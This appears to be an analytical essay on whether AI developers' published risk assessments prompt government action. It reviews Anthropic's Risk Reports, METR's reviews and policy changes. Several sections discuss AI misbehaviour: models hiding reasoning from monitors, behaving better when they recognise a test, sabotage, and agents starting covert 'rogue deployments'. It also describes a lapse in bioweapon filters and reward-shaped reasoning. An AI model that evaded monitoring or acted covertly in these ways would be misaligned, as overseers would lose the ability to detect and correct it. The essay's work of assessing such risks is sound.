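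Let *p* be the assessor's estimate of the chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Let *C* be the company's loss from declaring a crossing, and *L* its loss, through later harm and lost trust, from failing to declare a real one. A company that weighs only these losses will declare when *pL* exceeds *C*, or when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. Suppose *L* is 100. If declaring means only publishing an awkward report, and *C* is 5, the company will declare when *p* exceeds 5 percent. If declaring means a pause, and *C* is 80, it will wait until *p* exceeds 80 percent. A reader who sees "not crossed" can then conclude only that the assessor's estimate is at most 80 percent.

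Decisive evidence removes most of this distortion, because at 99 percent the company declares under both rules and at 1 percent it declares under neither. The consequence affects the finding only when the evidence is ambiguous, which is also when nobody outside the company can prove it wrong.

The ASL-3 decision fits this account. Anthropic applied the stricter protections without being sure it had to, and later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. It also says the requirement pushed it to build better safeguards, so automatic consequences can have benefits that reporting alone would not. The decision doesn't show how the company would have judged a model if the result might have forced it to stop work.

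The evidence for actual pressure is the testimony of Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who was arguing for a change he had led. His testimony deserves some weight because he was admitting a weakness in the company's assessments. Franker findings from Anthropic after February 2026 would support his account. The company did report a higher alignment risk in August 2026, which is consistent with greater frankness, but the incidents it cited could have led to the same revision under the old policy.

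### The suspicion that developers exaggerate

Officials also have reason to fear that companies overstate risk. A company that warns its model is dangerous is advertising how capable the model is. A company that already has expensive safeguards may gain from a law that requires smaller rivals to adopt them, and a company that supplies the evidence of danger can influence what the law requires. GovAI notes that company safety policies served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

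None of this shows that any particular warning was exaggerated, and some companies may have understated the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies with the help of an outside panel, found that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public more than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified.

Both biases can exist in the same company. A developer risks little by talking about the dangers of future AI, and may gain attention, but it would lose a great deal by finding that its current model is too dangerous to sell. Officials should therefore discount a general warning more than a specific finding that hurts the company making it.

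### What a pause would add to a warning

An action that goes against a developer's own interests can show that it is sincere about a risk rather than exaggerating, which a statement alone can't do. GovAI uses this argument to criticize the 2026 change. It argues that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have spurred others to act. It says a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies going ahead "will not trigger the same reaction".

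In an example with invented figures, a developer that truly expects a catastrophe would gain 60 if the government restrained the whole industry, and a developer that exaggerates the risk would gain 20 from publicity and from rules that burden its rivals. Either would lose 2 by issuing a written warning. Both will issue one if they expect the government to respond, so the official can't tell them apart. Either would lose 40 by pausing, so only the sincere developer would pause.

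The example also shows when a pause stops working as a signal. A sincere developer loses 40 by pausing and expects to gain 60*s*, where *s* is the probability that the government responds, so it pauses only when *s* exceeds two-thirds. If the chance is 30 percent, the expected gain is only 18, and even a developer that is certain of the danger will carry on. Officials would be wrong to take its continued work as proof that it didn't believe its own warning. This is the strongest reason to take Karnofsky's position seriously, because it explains how a sincere company could refuse to pause even though people would believe no other signal.

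The credibility of a pause also depends on which developer pauses. A developer far behind its competitors might lose only 10 by pausing. A company in that position that was exaggerating the risk would pause too, because it would gain 20. Karnofsky makes a similar point when he compares AI development to a race in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw.

GovAI presents its view of how governments would react as a judgement and cites no case of either event. It also thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and it prefers that companies be honest about their constraints rather than make commitments they won't follow. If GovAI is right about the pause, the policy change gave up a signal that Anthropic would probably never have sent. The promise to pause may still have had some value, because openly breaking it would have attracted scrutiny and possibly regulators.

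Companies can also offer to pause if others do. *Coordinated Pausing* examined how developers might stop together when one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for slowing or pausing development under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute objects that every such offer depended on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and that none defined what would start or end a pause. A company making such an offer may sincerely want everyone to stop and still reasonably refuse to stop alone. But it gives up nothing until the others accept, so an official learns little more from the offer than from a written warning.

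### What regulators learn from a withdrawn promise

Many people understood Anthropic's policy as a firm promise, although it had always contained an exception. An early essay in favour of such policies was titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, took the policy to mean that the company would stop building its tools if they became too capable for it to control. GovAI reports complaints that Anthropic let people think the policy was more binding than it was, and that some people now doubt the company's newer commitments as well.

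Karnofsky considered two lessons that regulators might draw. One is that companies never meant to meet the standards they had recommended, and that nobody should base policy on those standards. The other is that a company had admitted it can't keep risks low without regulation, so governments can't leave the matter to companies. He thought both were mostly true and preferred that regulators know this.

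The lesson regulators draw probably depends on what the company does next. GovAI argues that if the real obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for binding rules than it has so far. A company that withdraws a promise while lobbying for a law that would bind it gives regulators some evidence that its support for the standard was sincere.

Other companies' behaviour makes the dismissive reading easier to accept. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, METR's director, Chris Painter, welcomed the emphasis on transparent reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect. If risk rises a little in each report and no level requires a response,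 officials may never reach a point where they have to decide whether to act.

### Six conditions for intervention

These arguments suggest six conditions under which a high stated risk should lead to government intervention. The conditions are useful only if evidence could count against them, so each needs a description of a case that would contradict it.

The officials who can act must believe the claim. They needn't be certain, but they must think the danger is likely enough to outweigh the drawbacks of acting. If a government restricted a model while its officials dismissed the developer's warning, that would be evidence against this condition. It would suggest that the government acted for some other reason, such as a dispute with the company.

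Under this theory, a high stated risk brings government action only if outsiders can check the claim. Officials who suspect exaggeration need a test they can repeat or a reviewer with access to the evidence. This condition would look unnecessary if governments regularly intervened on a developer's word alone. It would also lose support if independent confirmation did not affect whether or how quickly they acted.

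The harm must be near and concrete. METR's exception required immediate danger, and an official can explain a named weakness in widely used software more easily than a possible loss of control over future systems. If a government adopted strict limits because of a distant risk, without a demonstration or an incident, that would be evidence against this condition.

A high stated risk brings government action only if a legal power to act already exists. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, and a new law could hardly have been passed that quickly. If legislatures passed new powers within weeks of a warning, the lack of an existing power would delay action only briefly. Companies might also comply with informal requests, but that would not be intervention in the sense used here.

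Under this theory, a high stated risk brings government action only if officials have a specific remedy to order. Officials with the power to halt a release always have at least that option, though it is crude. They have fewer remedies to order when the danger is that a capable state will steal a model, because, as Anthropic notes, a report by the research organisation RAND described the security needed against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". If officials issued and enforced orders to reduce a risk without specifying how, that would count against this condition.

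Finally, the government must be willing to accept the political and competitive harm that acting could cause. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that government action on AI safety had moved slowly. Karnofsky observed that lawmakers more readily require what companies already do. The laws in California, New York and the European Union fit this pattern, as they require companies to publish safety frameworks, which several companies had already written voluntarily. If a government imposed an expensive restriction on a leading domestic developer during intense foreign competition and without much public pressure, that would be strong evidence against this condition.

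Those disclosure laws also show that the six conditions can't explain every AI law. Anthropic says voluntary policies helped inform the laws, and doesn't attribute them to any finding that a model was dangerous. Governments can therefore regulate AI without a high stated risk, and a law that follows a warning may have passed even without it.

If each of the six conditions held in 70 percent of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 12 percent (0.7<sup>6</sup>). At 90 percent each, all six would hold in about 53 percent. These figures are probably too low because the conditions are not fully independent, since a claim that outsiders can check is also easier to believe. Still, a government might ignore most warnings even if no single obstacle were very common.

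A fair test of the theory has to include warnings that brought no response, because cases of intervention alone can't show which conditions lead governments to act. It also has to use evidence from before the decision to judge whether the conditions were met. Once a government has acted, almost anyone will think the burden of acting was bearable, and if it hasn't, an observer can always say that officials didn't really believe the claim.

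## What published assessments have said and how well they have held up

A developer's warning or reassurance improves a decision only if it is accurate when someone relies on it. Few documents are available to check for accuracy. Anthropic published a trial report on misalignment in October 2025, a report on a single model in early 2026, and full Risk Reports in February and August 2026. METR used non-public material to review the first two reports and one section of the February Risk Report. In May 2026, METR also described the findings of its own assessment of four companies.

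None of the models assessed in these documents has caused a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the ratings were accurate, because catastrophes would be rare even if the companies had badly underestimated the risk. Better tests are whether the evidence supported each rating, whether missing facts came out later, and whether the document arrived in time.

### How Anthropic makes a Risk Report

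Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic chooses a coverage date up to 30 days before it publishes a report, so the information may be a month old when readers get it. The report must cover every model the company offered to the public on that date. It must also cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks, through misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that it could be thorough without having to include last-minute changes.

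Staff experts write the draft. For each threat, they describe how the harm could happen, the test results, the safeguards in place and how much absolute risk remains. Anthropic must also rate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. It must then report any notable departure from the safeguards it described last time and review its decisions to use new models internally, so that readers can check one report against the next. Colleagues, and usually outside experts, criticise the draft before executives approve it.

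Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge significant absolute risk, but it has not yet reported a high level of absolute risk. In February it rated the absolute risk from automated research by assuming that every developer had models and practices like its own. METR agreed with the rating under that assumption, but the assumption leaves out competitors with weaker safeguards.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report's redactions serious enough to require an external review. But this applies only to reports on models past the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic judges whether a model has passed it. Anthropic has reasons to avoid finding that a model has passed the threshold, so unless the Trust asks for a review, the company controls whether it must have one.

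Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there, and the Trust must approve each one. They see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They judge whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements. But Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, so it is possible that no outsider will read all of it.

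### The pilot report of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might, of their own accord, act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The report considered nine routes to harm, such as undermining safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

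For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team and sample test data. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions the report's argument depended on, but could not publish the answers.

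METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. The redactions that mattered to its assessment covered the computing power used for Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR used this information to help rule out a dramatic jump in ability, so public readers had to trust METR on that point.

METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's monitors check that text for signs of bad intent. METR thought a simple harmful aim might not need writing out, so Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the tests revealing it. METR considered this unlikely and agreed with the overall conclusion. It also rejected some minor arguments, such as Anthropic's claim that the model's weakness against trick prompts was a sign of limited competence, which METR considered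 barely evidence.

Anthropic changed its report in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic also told readers what kind of information about the models' abilities it had redacted.

In METR's view, the evidence supported the rating, and the public version left out little that mattered. But the report came too late to inform the release of Opus 4 in May. Anthropic completed the main draft on August 20 and published the report nearly ten weeks later (Anthropic, 2025). This delay was acceptable for a practice run, but a government deciding whether to allow the release would have needed the report months earlier.

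### The report on Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same kind of argument to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's reviewers again saw an unredacted version, including five passages missing from the public text, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

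METR's main doubt was whether Anthropic's tests would detect bad behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident in the rating because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

A few weeks without known incidents are good evidence against common, visible misbehaviour but poor evidence against rare misbehaviour. If a model did something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, the chance of seeing no case in a million tasks would be about 1 in 22,000. If it did so in one task out of 100 million, that chance would be 99 percent. Anthropic couldn't have had this evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore showed that the rating was reasonable in March, but was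 weaker evidence that it was reasonable on the day of release.

Anthropic revised the report after METR's comments, and METR reviewed both versions. It recommended that people read its review of the original.

### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. METR reviewed the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic reasoned that the model could not easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers, and that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

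The most important question in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 30 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero, so no set of answers could have supported a rating of "very low".

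Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR worried that following up only with these five could push answers in one direction, though it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw. It also thought the survey's wording, which referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", may have encouraged low answers.

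METR also disputed the reasoning. It argued that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if models ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. It added that Anthropic had not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity.

METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer, so it dropped one significant and one minor issue from an updated version of its review, but it kept its criticisms of the survey's design and the reasoning.

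A correct rating is of limited use to an official if the evidence for it is inadequate. Someone who had read only the Risk Report would have had no good way to tell whether its "very low" rating was well supported or correct by luck. METR's review was also late. METR began on March 6 and sent Anthropic its final versions on April 27. In the meantime, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover.

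Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7, assessed the new model separately. Three days later, Anthropic issued corrections and kept a public list of the changes. One correction clarified that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the company's monitoring system. A reader of the original could have overestimated how thoroughly the company had tested its safeguards.

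### METR's assessment of four companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing about it. METR also prepared private reports on the individual companies, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it.

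This sounds much more alarming than Anthropic's "very low", but both statements could be true because METR was describing what agents could start, while Anthropic was estimating the chance of a catastrophe after safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents have a 10 percent chance each year of starting such a deployment, the company stops 95 percent of these deployments in time, and 1 percent of the rest lead to a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 0.005 percent. An official who reads only one of the statements could easily end up too worried or too relaxed.

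METR's assessment was timelier than its reviews because it covered models before their release, and it drew on evidence from several competitors. But its main conclusion is about AI companies in general, so it can't show a regulator which one has the weakest safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organization takes no payment for its risk assessments. Companies give it access to models and free use of them, though, and it would lose much of its evidence if they stopped cooperating.

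### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, with a coverage date of July 15, the earliest its policy allowed. The report did not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after that date, but it did cover an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic considered somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release Model 2.

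The most serious correction concerned Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which should have blocked dangerous requests from contractors who gave feedback on its models' answers but did not check them for eleven months. The blogger thezvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filters missed this traffic because the company's systems had marked it as internal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) dates the gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, to April 2026. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

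The gap already existed when Anthropic published its February report, so the report's original rating for this risk was incomplete. Anthropic later judged the rating too low as well, and changed it from "very low" to "low". METR could not have caught the mistake in its May review, because it did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

The gap does not show that anyone got help with a weapon. If one person in a million wanted to build one, the chance of at least one such person among 50,000 would be about 5 percent, and that person would also have had to discover that the filters were off. Anthropic was more worried that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere. This seems right, because a failure that lasts eleven months is evidence of how well a company checks its own safeguards.

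#### From "very low" to "low"

For misalignment, Anthropic set out its argument more formally than before. It defined risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour that safeguards fail to stop. Each part of that risk is a product:

risk = *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that a type of misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic multiplied these for each of three types and added the results: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It argued separately that it had considered enough routes to harm, and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned was low.

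The result depends heavily on Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert abilities, meaning they can't undermine the company's oversight without leaving signs. If that claim is wrong, several other parts of the argument fail too. Suppose *p* is 1 percent and safeguards normally stop 90 percent of the harm, so *u* is 10 percent. Their product is 0.1 percent. But the company is unlikely to have stopped a type of misalignment it hasn't noticed. If *u* is close to 100 percent in those cases, the product is close to 1 percent, ten times higher. The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection to Anthropic's view that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit harm from unknown, widespread misalignment.

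When Anthropic raised the rating after the cybersecurity incidents, it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". But as thezvi points out, the company had already rated the risk from deliberate misalignment alone as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so the overall rating couldn't be "very low". Anthropic's argument also relies on the company noticing misbehaviour, so it should be less confident after discovering its own models' intrusions only when it reviewed old test runs following events at OpenAI.

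Anthropic also admitted in the report that the system that scored some models during training had accidentally seen their written reasoning. A model rewarded partly for its reasoning may learn to write what looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic estimated that the error affected 0.2 percent of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview. It had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. Earlier assessments that relied on the models' reasoning may therefore have given it too much weight.

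#### Evidence on automated research and weapons

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before. This time it had better evidence than the February survey. It tested whether models could find the cause of technical problems that its staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview handled reliably. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 on 50.3 percent. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. That threshold is the company's own judgement, but readers can see how far the models are from it and follow the change over time, which they couldn't do with the survey.

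Findings that a threshold was not crossed are harder to compare across reports because the definitions change. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, shortly before it released Mythos 5, and its definition of the one for automated research a week before the August coverage date. The company may have had good reasons for both changes. In thezvi's view, though, the new weapons threshold focuses on whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help someone develop such weapons.

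The evidence for a finding can also stay the same while the models improve. MCNAIR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment of Mythos 5.1, which came out in September. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for novel weapons dated from May. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger tests with human participants and commission independent assessments.

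No outside organisation formally reviewed the August report before publication. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review but did not. Even so, the report compares well with earlier ones on completeness, because Anthropic disclosed several embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, came to see their value because of these disclosures. Readers still cannot tell how many failures the company left out or has yet to discover.

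The news coverage shows how a rating can distract from the facts behind it. Axios and most other outlets led with the rise in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web argued that the gap in the weapons filters was more serious. A reader who followed only the rating would have learned that Anthropic was slightly more worried, but not that one of its main safeguards had been missing for a large group of people for almost a year.

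### Words or numbers

Companies' verbal ratings are hard to compare because they measure different things. Anthropic rates absolute risk, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with a 2021 baseline, and Google DeepMind asks whether an unmitigated risk is "material". An official told that one model posed a "low" risk, a second had crossed a threshold and a third posed no material risk could not say which was the most dangerous.

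Even a single assessor may use the words loosely. In its October 2025 review, METR agreed in the summary that the risk was "low" and in the main text that it was "very low". The difference seemed unimportant at the time, but ten months later Anthropic's move from one term to the other made headlines.

Numbers would make such changes easier to interpret. A company could describe a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent and a rise from 0.1 to 5 percent as the same move from "very low" to "low", but an official who saw the numbers could respond to them differently. Readers can also add and multiply numbers to check whether the overall rating follows from its parts. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic's staff survey either include an option for chances below 1 percent or let respondents enter any percentage.

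The main objection is that nobody has the evidence to justify a precise figure. In its discussion of automated research, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. It would also take a long time to discover that a figure was wrong, because a decade without a catastrophe would barely help to distinguish a risk of 1 percent a year from one of 0.1 percent. The chance of such a decade is about 90 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. A company could therefore publish a reassuringly low figure, knowing that no one could prove it wrong.

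Yet Anthropic did publish numbers for one of the hardest cases, novel biological weapons. According to thezvi's account of the August report, the company estimated three probabilities:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A given group or state tries to develop such a weapon | 1 to 10 percent |
| An attempt succeeds | 1 to 10 percent |
| Someone then releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident, within a decade | 5 to 20 percent |

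Multiplying the low figures gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 for each group or state, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these figures if there are ten such groups or states.

The highest estimate in this range is 400 times the lowest, a gap large enough to determine whether very expensive precautions are worthwhile. Anthropic noted that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and thought a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage. If the expected losses from a 1 percent chance of another COVID-19 are $200 billion a year, those from a weapon ten times as damaging would be about $400 billion a year at the high end of the range and $1 billion at the low end.

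Giving numbers instead of the word "unlikely" also lets critics object to particular steps. The blogger thezvi thinks the estimated chance of release is far too low, asks how many groups or states Anthropic counted, and points out that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives.

This example suggests that the evidence can support a range even where it can't support a single figure. A range still needs a best estimate beside it. The simple average of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 is about 1 in 100, but the geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, so sensible readers could interpret the same range in ways that differ tenfold. Misalignment risk is harder to divide into steps because the probabilities depend on each other, but a company could still give figures for what it can measure, such as how much deliberately planted misbehaviour its monitors catch. It could also say what evidence would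 change its rating, which METR asked Anthropic to spell out more clearly in October 2025.

### Publishing what embedded evaluators find

Outside reviewers who wait for a finished report will usually reach a judgement after the model has been released. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff, could reach one before release. In a limited version of this, a METR employee tested Anthropic's monitoring system for the August report and found several new weaknesses, though Anthropic said none was as severe as the ones it already knew about.

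An embedded evaluator's findings could reach outsiders in several ways:

| Arrangement | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company sees the findings | Staff can speak freely and start repairs at once | Outsiders learn nothing and can't press for changes |
| A joint public report on several companies, with private detail for each | A view of the whole industry | Nobody outside can tell which company has which problem |
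| The evaluator publishes, but the company can veto | Detailed public criticism, when the company allows it | Readers may never see the worst findings |
| The evaluator publishes, and the company can only redact | Bad news reaches the public | Companies may offer less access, and staff may be more guarded |
| A government gets the full findings and the public gets a short verdict | Officials can act on the detail | Legislators can't use the reasons in public debate |
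| The evaluator publishes a fixed-form verdict on set dates | A missing verdict is itself a warning | There is little room for uncertainty |

METR's May 2026 review used the veto arrangement, which allowed Anthropic to block publication. Anthropic did not block the review or redact anything. METR wants Anthropic to be able only to redact future reviews, not block them, which is close to what Anthropic's policy already promises for a full external review.

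A veto can mislead readers even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, 20 of them find a serious problem, and companies block half of those. The public then sees 90 reviews, and 10 of them (11 percent) report a serious problem, although the true share is 20 percent. Letting companies withdraw from an assessment without telling anyone would cause the same distortion.

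A company's veto is much less of a problem when the public knows a review is under way. Anthropic allowed METR to say throughout that it was reviewing the February report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. A company that wants people to trust its veto could therefore announce every review when it begins. It could still protect secrets, but using the veto to hide a bad result would look suspicious.

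Anthropic bars people with close personal relationships at the company from acting as external reviewers, but a reviewer with continuing access who works beside its staff for months is likely to form some. Publication rules can't fix this problem. Rotating evaluators would reduce the risk, but it would also mean replacing people just as they came to understand the company's systems.

A weakness in a safeguard should stay private until the company has fixed it, but an evaluator could publish a disagreement about the overall level of risk immediately, before the company releases the model.

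## How companies and software owners changed their security after assessments

If assessments improve security anywhere, they should do so first at the companies that write them. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 is a useful case because Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the work from inside the company, later described what changed. Anthropic applied the standard because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it, so an uncertain finding was enough to start the work.

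### What ASL-3 changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy made its models harder to jailbreak on chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. Researchers prioritized new filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Engineers had to fit the filters into live products and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and outside platforms that offered the models had to run the same filters. The teams had different managers and priorities. Karnofsky credits the policy with giving them one declared goal, though he is unsure whether that goal deserved so much of the company's energy.

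Publication seems to have helped too. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the standard, and Karnofsky found that writing it helped staff see where their protections were weakest. Later, when someone proposed exempting a customer or changing the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is direct evidence, though from one employee, that disclosure can discourage a company from quietly weakening a safeguard. But disclosure could only have this effect on changes that people knew about. During the same period, the filters failed to screen Anthropic's contractors for eleven months without anyone noticing.

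The effect on protection against theft was more mixed. Anthropic expanded its security capacity and concentrated on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Such limits slow theft because the weights of a large model fill a very large file. A thief who could take only 1 gigabyte an hour, for example, would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to copy a 1-terabyte file.

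Karnofsky considers the extra capacity a clear gain and the data limits a reasonable bet. But he worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought ASL-3 meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thought unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably meet even without the data limits. An outsider who learned that Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 security would know that the company had worked on the problem, but not exactly which thieves it could stop.

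Chris Painter of METR saw a similar effect at several companies. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) said that safety policies had brought hiring and resources to security that he did not think would otherwise have come. He explained that executives tend to see new models as vital to the company and security as secondary. If a policy doesn't allow the next model to go ahead without better protection, unfinished security work can hold up the product, which gives executives a commercial reason to pay for that work.

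Painter and Karnofsky worked on these policies, so their impressions are weaker evidence than figures on hiring and spending would be. The mechanism Painter describes also doesn't depend much on disclosure, because an assessment that no outsider read could have the same effect if executives took the policy seriously.

### Why protection against states produced less urgency

RAND's report on securing model weights, which Painter calls very influential on company policies, ranks security by the attackers it should stop. The lower levels correspond to ordinary commercial practice. Security Level 3 (SL3) should deter non-state hacking groups, roughly the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. Higher levels are meant to protect against states. At SL5, the highest, a company could withstand the best-resourced states even if its weights were one of their top targets. RAND considered SL5 impossible for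 now and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach thresholds calling for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky observed that this prospect produced less urgency than ASL-3 had. Staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security step by step and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. He concluded that a target motivates people most when it is ambitious but achievable.

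Smaller developers could run into this problem earlier. One person told Painter that meeting advanced security requirements might mean taking an entire team of 30 off AI research. Reporting a higher risk therefore doesn't always lead to more protection, because developers may be unable to provide the protection needed.

In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it published a roadmap of security goals that it had checked with the people who would have to meet them. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and performance reviews to create most of the pressure that the old promise did, but he says this is an open question.

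### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that such abilities would soon spread and asked other organisations to improve their security. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. *When the Attacker Is an Agent* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and puts Anthropic's contribution at $100 million in usage credits. More than 40 other organisations received access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements.

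The first results came in May. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic services, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks' latest release included more than five times the usual number of fixes. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model.

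Mozilla's figure is the most useful for judging cause, because Mozilla had already searched Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and found less than a tenth as many. So Mozilla would have searched its code with AI anyway, and the new model probably made the search much more productive, unless Mozilla also searched harder the second time.

But this was an effect of using the model rather than of reading about its dangers. Anthropic's assessment led it to hold back the general release and give defenders early access, and the defenders then used the model to find flaws. Isolating the effect of the warning would require looking at organisations that heard it but had no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic claims that Glasswing spurred many of them to check their code with publicly available models. In three weeks, customers of a new product, Claude Security, used one such model,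 Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Some of them may have been responding to the warning, but Anthropic was also offering them a convenient new tool.

#### From finding flaws to fixing them

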